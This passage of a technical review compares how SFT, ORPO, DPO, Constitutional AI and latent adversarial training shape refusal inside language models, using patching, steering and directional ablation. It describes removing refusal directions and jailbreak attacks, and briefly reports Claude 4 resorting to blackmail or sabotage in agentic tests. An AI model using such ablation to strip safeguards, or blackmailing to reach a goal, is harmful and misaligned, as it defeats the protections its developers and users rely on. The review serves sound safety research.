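Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to estimate a difference-in-means direction at every layer of each model. In all three model families, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

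The appendix plots most of the cosines as curves without stating values. The paper does give figures for SFT and ORPO, the closest pair in Gemma, whose cosine falls slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. These cosines correspond to angles of about 37° and 44°, so ablating one model's direction in the other would leave 36% to 48% of the squared signal.

How similar the directions are also depends on the layer. In Gemma, all three partly converge in layers 13 to 21 of 42 and then separate again. In Qwen, only SFT and ORPO converge in the middle layers, and convergence is weakest in Llama.

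A cosine of 0.72 to 0.8 may reflect only ordinary drift. Tsatsos measured a range of rotations for instruction tuning that includes 30°. If two training runs each turn the direction by 30° and the shifts are unrelated, the cosine between the results is cos² 30°, or 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare unrelated directions or repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the directions from two ordinary SFT runs would differ. They did resample the prompts, and the re-estimated directions had cosines above 0.9 with the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where the cosines fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The choice of prompts therefore explains little of the gap in Llama and Gemma. The more convincing result is that reasoning SFT differed most from the other two methods in all three families, since random drift would be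 unlikely to produce the same outlier each time.

Labunets found much less movement between OLMo checkpoints. However, each OLMo stage continues from the previous one, while Nguyen and colleagues started every run from the base model.

They also compared the strength of the signal, measured at each layer as the length of r divided by the average length of the activations. In Llama and Qwen, the signal from SFT and ORPO peaked around two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the network and then declined, while the signal from reasoning SFT rose gradually without a sharp peak. In Gemma, by contrast, ORPO's signal was largest in the late layers, and reasoning SFT's signal had two separate high regions.

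Nguyen and colleagues take the gradual rise as a sign that reasoning SFT distributes refusal instead of concentrating it. But they measured only the length of r, not the stable rank. The timing of the refusal could also produce this pattern, as it could with extended refusals. In the paper's sample outputs, Gemma's reasoning starts much the same way for harmful and harmless requests, and the verdict comes a little later. If the researchers took activations at the end of the prompt, they could have missed a strong refusal direction that doesn't appear until just before the verdict.

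The delay probably doesn't fully explain the difference. After reasoning SFT, Llama sometimes refused direct requests without writing any reasoning first, yet its direction still differed most from the other two.

Separate evidence suggests that ordinary refusal makes little use of reasoning. Hu and colleagues ranked attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, by how well their outputs predicted whether an answer to a commonsense question was right. They then disabled the top 10% of heads in the first 11 layers. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the questions fell from 41% to 24%, close to guessing, but its rate of safe replies to harmful requests only fell from 100% to 99.6%. Running the same test on a model trained with reasoning would show whether its refusals depend on those heads. Hu and colleagues also found that their final model, which had preference training after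 reasoning SFT, stayed safe when a marker in the prompt made it skip its reasoning, so at least some of its refusal doesn't need written reasoning.

### How patching locates a mechanism

Activation patching tests which components matter by copying activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

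Nguyen and colleagues ran the model on a harmful prompt and replaced one activation with its value from a harmless prompt. They scored the result by how strongly the model favoured its likeliest refusal word over its likeliest compliant word:

effect = (patched score − harmful score) ÷ (harmless score − harmful score)

If the score is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, a patch that lowers the harmful prompt's score to 1 has an effect of (−5) ÷ (−10) = 0.5, so the component supports refusal. A patch that raises that score to 8 has an effect of −0.2, so the component suppresses refusal.

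This kind of patch tests whether a component is necessary, so it can miss components that back each other up, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn.

Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient of the score by the change in each activation. This assumes that the score changes linearly with each activation. For example, if moving an activation by a changes the score by 2a − a², the slope at the start is 2. For a = 3, the estimate is therefore +6, but the true change is −3, so even the sign is wrong. Zhang and Wang traced most of this error to how later layers respond to the change in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). In one comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as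 large on average.

Nguyen and colleagues patched whole layers, chose the five with the largest effects, and used attribution patching, an approximation, only to shortlist attention heads in those layers. They then measured the shortlisted heads and the MLPs exactly. This is a sensible way to save computation, but a head that attribution patching scored too low would never be measured exactly. In Gemma and Qwen, the estimated and exact effects of several MLPs had opposite signs. The researchers think training changed how these MLPs interact with refusal. Approximation error is a simpler explanation, especially since harmful and harmless prompts can differ in many ways and produce large changes in activation.

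The largest layer effects came late in the network for every model. This is mostly a consequence of the method, because the last layer's residual stream determines the next word, and replacing it with the one from the harmless run reproduces that run's output. The component results therefore describe the end of the network. A search of the last few layers would miss an attention head like the one *How Alignment Routes* reports in an intermediate layer, which detects harmful content and triggers later heads to amplify refusal. Refusal depends on this head, although it accounts for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output.

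### Attention heads and MLPs

The table gives the main effects on refusal that Nguyen and colleagues measured with exact patching.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30: −0.33 | MLP in layer 31: +0.90 | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 | MLPs in layers 39 and 37: −0.44 and +0.25; heads close to zero | Much the same as SFT |
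| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | MLP in layer 31: −0.36 | MLP in layer 32: +0.48; strongest head: +0.19 |

In Llama, the component with the largest effect is an attention head under SFT and an MLP under the other two methods. The head has a negative effect in all three versions (−0.33, −0.20 and −0.15), so it works against refusal and isn't the source of the SFT model's refusal. The comparison also favours MLPs because each layer has only one, but 32 heads in Llama and Qwen and 16 in Gemma. A single MLP can therefore easily have a larger effect than any single head, even if the heads together matter as much.

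Nguyen and colleagues describe refusal in Gemma's SFT and ORPO models as redundant because all the components have similar effects. But redundant components should show little effect when patched one at a time. Effects of 0.24 and above suggest that refusal needs each component, or that every patch disturbs the model in a similar way. Patching a component with no role in refusal would help distinguish these explanations. With effects this similar, the ranking of components was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning SFT.

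MLPs dominated in Qwen whichever training objective was used, so the starting model matters too. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, however, attributes the concentration of refusal to the post-training recipe rather than to architecture. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also differ in much more than architecture, including the late pretraining data that mattered in *Similar Models Learn Differently*.

The paper also links these structures to particular jailbreaks. Role-play attacks succeeded 65% of the time against Llama's SFT model, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to attention heads that are sensitive to wording. Qwen was more vulnerable to encoded requests, and 18% of those with the vowels removed got past its ORPO version. These figures come from 60 prompts per attack. The Gemma results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because its SFT and ORPO versions have nearly the same component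 structure, yet StrongREJECT attacks succeeded 31% of the time on one and never on the other.

All three models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, so the component results may not hold at other sizes. *How Alignment Routes* covers models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and reports that ablating a single head had up to 58 times less effect at the largest size.

### Steering towards and away from refusal

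Nguyen and colleagues also tried to change refusal by adding a multiple α of the refusal direction to the activations at five layers. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one away from it. This usually worked better at the layers where the direction was strongest than at those where patching had the largest effects. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, α = 20 lowered attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% at the first set of layers, but only from 38.0% to 32.8% at the second.

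The side effects varied widely. Gemma's scores on 200 general-knowledge and reasoning questions stayed stable. Qwen's SFT model fell from 59% to 30% when steered at the more effective layers, and Llama's fell from 35.5% to zero at only α = 10. Since guessing would score about 25%, Llama had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The paper concludes that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. However, the same α can push a model with small activations much harder than one with large activations, and that alone might explain the difference.

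Pushing the model away from refusal is the closest thing to a removal test. In the Gemma model trained with ORPO, setting α to −20 reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the Qwen model trained with SFT, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0% and attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

Gemma's small rise may reflect the limits of steering rather than resistance. Steering subtracts a fixed amount along the direction, whereas directional ablation removes the whole component. If the component has a value of 100, subtracting 20 leaves most of it. This may well have happened in Gemma's ORPO model, which has an unusually strong refusal signal in its late layers. The steering also covered only five of the model's layers. These results therefore can't show that any of the three methods makes refusal harder to remove. That would require a full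 ablation of each model's self-extracted direction, which other researchers could run because Nguyen and colleagues have released their models.

Small differences in the steering results are hard to trust because each figure comes from a single run. At α = 0 nothing is added, so the choice of layers shouldn't matter, yet Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% on the general questions with one set of layers and 57.0% with the other. In two matched runs of Gemma's ORPO model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

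### The proposed trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should satisfy three conditions. Refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should preserve general ability, and developers should be able to correct safety behaviour with small, local edits. They call this a trilemma because none of their methods achieved all three.

Steering single attention heads, tested as a local correction, left attack success almost unchanged in Gemma's SFT model. In Gemma's ORPO model, it slightly raised over-refusal when it should have lowered it. In Llama's SFT model, the intervention could make the model just repeat the question even at zero strength, so the failure there is partly due to the steering tool itself.

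The first and third conditions are in tension, because if refusal doesn't depend on any one component, editing one component can't change it much. The second condition doesn't obviously conflict with either. Gemma's ORPO model arguably met the first two, since its effects were spread evenly and its general scores held up under steering. The paper treats the model's over-refusal as a flaw, but over-refusal is a different problem from losing general ability under steering. Each of the three methods falls short somewhere, but this doesn't establish that a fourth would too.

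Making over-refusal easy to correct is also a questionable goal for models with public weights. If a developer can reduce it with a small edit to one component, someone else may be able to remove refusal entirely with a similar edit.

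## Constitutional AI, AI feedback and preference training

Preference training relies on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers make these judgements. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict them, and its scores become the reward for training the chat model. In Constitutional AI, a language model following written principles makes the judgements about harm. The method is also intended to make the chat model engage with the request and explain its objection when it refuses. Either change might alter the model's internal mechanism of refusal.

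### Critique, revision and AI preferences

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. The model answered each request, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers to about 183,000 such requests, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They left the critiques out of the training examples, so the model learned to give the revised answer directly, whereas models trained with deliberative alignment reason over rules first.

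In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. Another language model is given both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and selects the less harmful answer. Its probabilities for the two answers become the label. Humans still judge helpfulness, and the preference model is trained on about 135,000 human comparisons and 183,000 AI comparisons. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

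The preference model gives each answer a score r. If the label gives answer A a probability p of being better than answer B, the usual loss on the pair is

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

where σ is again the logistic function. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when r_A − r_B equals log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A label of 0.6 therefore calls for a gap of about 0.4 between the scores, and a label of 0.99 for a gap of 4.6. This mattered in practice. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the chat model learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by keeping the labels between 0.4 and 0.6.

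Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than the RLHF models. The new models almost never gave evasive replies, whereas the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often did, probably because the workers who labelled its data had rewarded evasion. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones. The difference in style therefore reflects the criteria the labellers used, and human labellers given the same instructions might have produced it too.

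### How Anthropic's practice has changed

Anthropic has used constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a document of about 29,000 words that explains the reasons behind them, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. Claude now uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data: documents that teach the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers, which are the only kind that corresponds to the AI preference labels of 2022.

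*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the reason for the change. When Anthropic trained Claude 4 in 2025, most of its safety data came from ordinary chat-based RLHF. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in tests where it acted on its own and could use them to reach a goal. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do this kind of thing in similar situations only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

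A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of these examples. Most of its benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Anthropic now combines training on constitutional documents and stories, fine-tuning on answers that fit the constitution, and reinforcement learning in varied settings.

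These experiments measured behaviour in staged dilemmas, not refusal or activations. They suggest that explanations in the training data change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, which is some reason to look for internal changes too. But current Claude models differ from an ordinary RLHF model in so many ways that even a clear internal difference would be hard to attribute to AI preference labels.

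### Two predictions about the mechanism

Labunets's work on repeated openings gives a reason to expect constitutional training to spread refusal over more directions, because revised answers that discuss the particular request should begin in more varied ways than stock refusals do. However, Bai and colleagues did not count openings, and when they continued reinforcement learning for too long, their models added the same reassuring phrases to most replies to harmful prompts. Variety may also matter less than it seems, because the different directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* behaved similarly under steering.

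The loss suggests the opposite prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, describes AI feedback as using an AI's estimate in place of the probability that a human prefers one answer, so only p changes in the formula above. If human and AI labellers gave every pair the same p, the training data would be identical, and the resulting models would differ only by chance.

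In practice, human and AI labels will differ, and Labunets's fine-tuning runs showed that the same algorithm can produce different internals from different data. Which answers the labellers prefer probably matters more than whether the labellers are human. To separate the two effects, researchers could have humans and a model each label the same pairs twice, once preferring short refusals and once preferring explained ones. They could then train a separate model on each of the four sets of labels and ablate the refusal direction extracted from that model.

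No known published experiment has done this, or has ablated the refusal direction in an open model trained with the full constitutional method. Outsiders can't run the test on Claude because they can't read or change its activations.

### The closest tests on open models

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons for open models on text based on Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents for them. Most were stories about AI characters, and around 2,000 were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult situation. The researchers kept the base version of Qwen3.5-4B frozen and trained only the add-on to predict this text. One type of add-on changes the residual stream at every layer:

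new activation = old activation + α · max(0, w · old activation + b) · v

Here v is a learned direction, and w and b determine how strongly to add it at each token. The strength α was 1 during training. Lowet and Kurzeja then attached the add-on to the chat version of the same model, which had already gone through its normal post-training.

Both v and w were nearly perpendicular to the chat model's difference-in-means refusal direction at the same layer. Even so, the add-on made the model harder to jailbreak. The table covers two attacks that build up to a harmful request over many turns. The results for the add-on are averages of three training runs.

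| Intervention on Qwen3.5-4B | Crescendo, change in attack success | ActorAttack, change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the refusal direction | −8 points (from 99%) | −7 points (from 95%) |
| Constitutional add-on | −13 points | −19 points |

The add-on also increased refusals of harmless questions by 16 to 24 points on one test set, compared with 10 points for the refusal direction.

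This might mean that constitutional text teaches a second mechanism for safe behaviour, but the cosine is weak evidence for that, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A perpendicular change in an early layer can also increase activation along the refusal direction in later layers. The tests measured whether the model's answers were harmful, so it may also have avoided harm without refusing. Lowet and Kurzeja did not ablate the refusal direction with the add-on switched on, which would show whether the protection depends on that direction. Their training used no critiques of the model's own answers and no preference labels, so it resembles Anthropic's newer document training more than the 2022 method.

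In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) put written principles in the prompt instead of training on them. They gave chat models requests that set two values against each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the activations to predict which value the answer would favour. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the predictive signal remained after they removed a refusal direction. Pushing activations along directions built from other pairs of values shifted the model's choices as intended in all eight pairs tested. The average shift was 43 points on a judge's scale, compared with 3 for random directions.

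Che and Wu did not train any of these models on the constitution in the prompts, so information about value conflicts can exist outside the refusal direction without such training. Anyone who finds similar structure in a constitutionally trained model would need to check whether an ordinary chat model has it too before attributing it to the constitution.

### What DPO changes

Preference training in general offers some indirect evidence, most of it from DPO, which needs no separate preference model. Write p₀ for the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before DPO. The loss on a pair is

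loss = −log σ(β [log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

where β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. The log probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens. If both answers begin with the same token, that token contributes equally to both terms and cancels, so DPO exerts no direct push on the opening. If they begin differently, the push on the first-token activation points from the rejected token's output vector towards the preferred one's.

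If the preferred response always starts with "I" and the rejected one with "Sure", preference training would therefore concentrate its updates much as SFT on stock refusals does. Pairs that compare a curt refusal with an explained one might not change the opening at all, so labels that favour explanations could leave a stock opening, and any effect it had on the activations, largely in place.

Early studies found that preference training left many of the model's original mechanisms intact. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2, a small older model, less toxic. The weights that promote toxic words barely changed, but the model's activations shifted away from the states that trigger them. A small edit brought the toxicity back. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain et al., 2024) studied SFT, DPO and unlearning, mainly in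 models trained on synthetic data. All three methods separated unsafe inputs from safe ones through small changes to the MLP weights. Jailbreak prompts evaded this separation because their activations were more like those of safe inputs.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared SFT and DPO directly, though on behaviours other than refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two habits: repeating itself, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each habit they selected the MLP units that best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, and found the main directions in which those units' activity varied. These directions span a subspace, which they compared before and after training:

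overlap = average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces

The overlap is 1 if training leaves the subspace unchanged and 0 if the new subspace is orthogonal to the original. Across both habits and both goals, the overlap averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT, with average angles of 7.6° and 25.1°. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing one.

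A simpler explanation is that DPO had little effect on behaviour in these runs, so it would be expected to change the representation little too. On the paper's two behaviour scores, models trained with DPO towards a habit differed by at most 0.04 from models trained away from it, while the gap for SFT was as large as 0.44. DPO also looked less conservative when it followed SFT. The average angle from the base model rose to 32.8° and was larger than after SFT alone in all four comparisons. A fairer comparison would match SFT and DPO on how much they changed behaviour.

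If the conclusion also holds for refusal, constitutional AI should change the refusal mechanism mostly during fine-tuning on revised answers, and less during reinforcement learning on AI preferences. But resistance to ablation can change even when the subspace doesn't, as the OLMo checkpoints showed.

### The same DPO recipe on matched models

How much refusal survives preference training also depends on the model's earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* showed this with six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, each trained on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. All six then went through identical SFT, which included refusals, and identical DPO on 60,000 pairs. The DPO data rewarded general helpfulness, so any loss of refusal was a side effect.

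After SFT, the copy that had finished on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the copy that had finished on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then cut refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three test sets and three training runs. When reinforcement learning on arithmetic replaced DPO, both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1.

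The protective text resembles constitutional AI in that it contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Another copy of the model finished training on text about values and how AI systems should behave. That text contained more explicit refusal language than the protective text but gave no consistent protection. This suggests that training on examples of principles applied to unsafe answers may help refusal survive later training more than training on statements of the principles does. However, the study did not test the critiques separately from the harmful scenarios.

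Most of the benefit disappeared when the same safety text came before a stretch of web text instead of after it. The benefit also nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens came at the end of a full-length pretraining run of 4 trillion tokens. The copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests, so part of the remaining effect was a general tendency to refuse.

One check compared AI and human preference data. The main DPO runs used UltraFeedback, which an AI scored, and a second set used votes by people on the website Chatbot Arena. With the human votes, refusal fell by 9.1 points in the web copy and 6.8 points in the safety copy. Both drops were much smaller than with the AI-scored data, but the human dataset had only about 20,000 usable comparisons, and training on it ran for a third as many steps. The two datasets also had different prompts and answers, so the result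 is weak evidence about the effect of using AI rather than human labels. The safety text reduced the loss of refusal with both datasets.

The study also measured internal changes in one pair of models. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost exactly the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, and their hidden activations drifted by similar amounts. Projecting activations onto a refusal direction did not clearly separate the two copies either, so none of these measurements would have shown which copy had lost more of its refusal.

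## Adversarial training on embeddings and hidden activations

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse under attack, whereas SFT and preference training teach it to refuse under normal conditions. In each training step, an attack searches for a small change to the prompt or the model's activations that elicits harmful text. A weight update then makes refusal more likely with that change still in place. The next attack runs against the updated model, so training keeps using changes that work on the current model.

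Some versions attack the activations directly, as directional ablation does, so they might be expected to protect against ablation too.

### Attack and update as one objective

Write h(x) for the activations on prompt x at the layer under attack, y for the answer the model should give, and δ for the change the attack makes. Training looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over examples of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(y given h(x) + δ) ]

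The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization updates the weights. The attack's size is limited to ε because an unlimited attack could overwrite the activation, and no choice of weights could defend against that. Researchers usually approximate the inner maximum with a few gradient steps.

An earlier method called R2D2 attacks the model by searching for tokens to append to a harmful request. This search is slow because tokens can't change gradually. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead changed the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Each embedding could shift by 5% to 10% of the typical embedding length, depending on the model. A training step on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

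The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real words, yet the training also helped against attacks written in text. One such attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% against the same kind of model trained on embeddings. These rates come from only 40 requests, and the attack still worked well on two of the other models. In a control run on Gemma, the same fine-tuning without the attack did not make the model more robust, so the perturbation matters. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It derives a bound on the harm that text attacks can do to a simplified transformer, and the bound tightens as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

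### Moving the attack into the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden activations rather than its input embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed the residual stream of Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 4 of 32. They reasoned that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so perturbing them can trigger a failure without anyone having to find the words that would cause it.

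Their attack is untargeted, as in the formula above: it makes the desired answer less likely and does not care what replaces it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a particular harmful answer to aim for. With p for the probability of an answer under the perturbation, the two sides minimise

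attack loss = −log p(harmful answer) − log(1 − p(refusal))

defence loss = −log p(refusal) − log(1 − p(harmful answer))

The model also trains on harmless requests without perturbation, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the losses used to choose the perturbation and to train the model are not exact opposites, but the two steps still work against each other in the same way.

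Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and combined LAT with training on embeddings. Compared with ordinary refusal training, their method lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B from 14.3% to 3.3% for rewritten requests, and from 13.5% to 6.8% for attacks that write the start of the model's reply. It also lowered the MMLU score from 63.9 to 61.3. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

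### Why scattering seemed likely

If refusal depends on one direction, the attack should find that direction quickly, since pushing against it weakens refusal the most. To keep refusing, the model would then need another way to recognise harmful requests. After enough rounds of training, the refusal signal should be spread across many directions, and removing any one of them should have little effect on refusal.

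The objective doesn't require this, however. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along one direction is above 1, and a harmful prompt puts it at 2. An attack with ε = 3 can lower it to −1 and stop the refusal. Training could raise the component to 6 on harmful prompts, so that the same attack lowers it only to 3. The model would then withstand the attack but depend on that direction as much as before. Ablation sets the component to zero whatever its starting value, so the increase gives no protection against it.

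*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the refusal direction is close to the most damaging perturbation of its size. This makes the second outcome more plausible, since much of LAT's effect may then be to strengthen refusal along that direction.

Directional ablation also affects more layers and tokens than the attacks used in training. It applies to every layer and every token, including those of the reply, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only four layers, and only at the prompt tokens. Casper and colleagues use latent perturbations to prepare a model for unforeseen inputs, and they state that they are not trying to defend against an attacker with access to hidden activations. A model that fails under ablation may therefore still serve their purpose.

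### Refusal in Llama 2 after LAT

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the prediction on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One was the released model with its ordinary safety training. The other two each had an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained with Casper and colleagues' code. During training, the attack perturbed the embeddings for one adapter and the residual stream at layer 4 for the other.

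They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each model, subtracted the activations within each pair, and applied singular value decomposition to the differences. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions, called components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for.

| Model | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 54% |
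| Embedding-level training | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to disperse refusal but concluded that it concentrates it. That conclusion is fair but incomplete. If these percentages are shares of the total squared length, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share, which gives about 2.0 for the ordinary model, 2.3 after embedding-level training and 1.9 after LAT. These differences are small. LAT had a larger effect on the second component, whose share quadrupled, mostly at the expense of the many minor components. The LAT model therefore seems to have two strong directions where the others have one.

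The second direction may help produce refusal, or it may reflect some other difference between the two prompt sets, such as style. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the harmful requests in common datasets share a commanding style, and that a model trained with R2D2 had partly learned to refuse that style. The model declined "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Ablating both components of the LAT model together, and then each alone, would show whether the second one supports refusal, but Abbas and colleagues ablated only one difference-in-means direction at a time.

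### Borrowed directions and a model's own

The directions for the ablation tests came from layer 14 at the last token of the prompt and were removed at all layers and positions. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused.

| Direction estimated from | Ordinary chat model | Embedding-level training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The ordinary chat model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
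| The LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

With self-extracted directions, embedding-level training looks clearly best and LAT looks worst. The paper describes LAT as more vulnerable than ordinary safety training. LAT did not help here, but the 3.5-point gap is within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether LAT increased vulnerability.

Part of the LAT model's apparent resistance came from using a direction that fitted it badly. With a direction estimated from the ordinary model, the LAT model had the highest refusal rate of the three, at 25.8%. Applying that one direction to all three models is the easiest way to compare them, but it would make LAT look like a modest improvement. An attacker who has the LAT model's weights can estimate a new direction from them, which lowers the refusal rate to 16.9%.

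Testing a model only with a direction extracted from its own activations can also overstate its resistance, as the embedding-trained model shows. Using its own direction left 38.1% of refusals in place, almost twice as many as in the ordinary model, but using the LAT model's direction left only 13.7%. Refusal in the embedding-trained model therefore depended heavily on a single direction, and the difference in means from its own activations was a poor estimate of it.

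Comparing the lowest refusal rate that any direction achieved on each model is more informative. The LAT model's direction produced the lowest rate in all three cases: 10.8% for the ordinary model, 13.7% after embedding-level training and 16.9% after LAT. By this measure LAT is the most robust of the three, though chance could easily explain its lead over embedding-level training, but not its lead over the ordinary model. The ranking could still change if someone tried more directions. For example, nobody applied the embedding-trained model's direction to the other two, and a gradient search like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used might find directions that lower all three rates further.

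Abbas and colleagues suggest that the LAT model's direction worked so well in all three models because the perturbations led the LAT model to explore more of its activation space and learn a more complete representation of refusal. A more modest explanation is that every difference in means mixes refusal with unrelated differences between the prompt sets, and LAT reduced the unrelated part. The LAT model would then give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all three models already shared. A shared direction is plausible because the models have the same underlying weights apart from the adapters. On this view, LAT makes the refusal direction easier to find but doesn't necessarily make the model depend on it more.

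### How much weight the experiment can bear

The comparison with the ordinary chat model is not well controlled. Both adapters received further fine-tuning that the ordinary model did not, so some of the differences might have appeared without any attack. Casper and colleagues included a suitable control in their own experiments by also training models under random perturbations of the same size, but Abbas and colleagues did not. The comparison between the two adapters is better controlled, because both underwent adversarial training and differ mainly in where the attack was applied.

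Each method also has only one adapter. The margins of error reflect the choice of 520 test prompts but not variation between training runs, so a second LAT adapter might easily differ from the first by a few points. The paper reports refusal rates only after ablation and does not test general ability.

Layer 14 was a reasonable choice: when Abbas and colleagues repeated the self-extracted test at other layers, layer 14 remained the most effective for all three models. In the LAT model, directions from layers 2 to 4 led to many invalid replies.

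The study used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and applied untargeted LAT at a single layer. Targeted LAT at four layers trains against a stronger attack and might change refusal differently.

### Later evidence from other models

The closest newer study, *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026), concerns text-level training. Lan, Li and colleagues followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2 and compared R2D2 with ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions. At each checkpoint they searched for the direction that best controlled refusal without disturbing the model's predictions on safe prompts. Under R2D2, the best direction stayed in a late layer for the first 100 steps and then moved to an early one.

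The effective rank, another measure of how many directions carry a signal, stayed near 1.24. This agrees with Abbas and colleagues that adversarial training need not spread refusal across many directions. But Lan and colleagues computed the rank from the candidate directions, each of which is already an average over prompts. The low rank shows that those averages are nearly parallel, though individual prompts could still vary a good deal.

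Removing the chosen direction at its layer, or three directions at once, restored refusal in the late R2D2 checkpoints, although it might have been expected to suppress refusal. It also made the model refuse more harmless prompts and give less useful answers. The procedure may have identified something other than a refusal direction in the usual sense, so the study doesn't settle whether R2D2 protects a model from ablation.

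The jailbreak tests in the same study raise a problem closely parallel to that of borrowed directions. Lan and colleagues first took a fixed set of jailbreaks made for one source checkpoint and tested them on every other checkpoint. They then used the same attack method to generate new jailbreaks for three of the R2D2 checkpoints.

| R2D2 training step | Success of replayed jailbreaks | Success of newly generated jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless prompts |
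|---|---|---|---|
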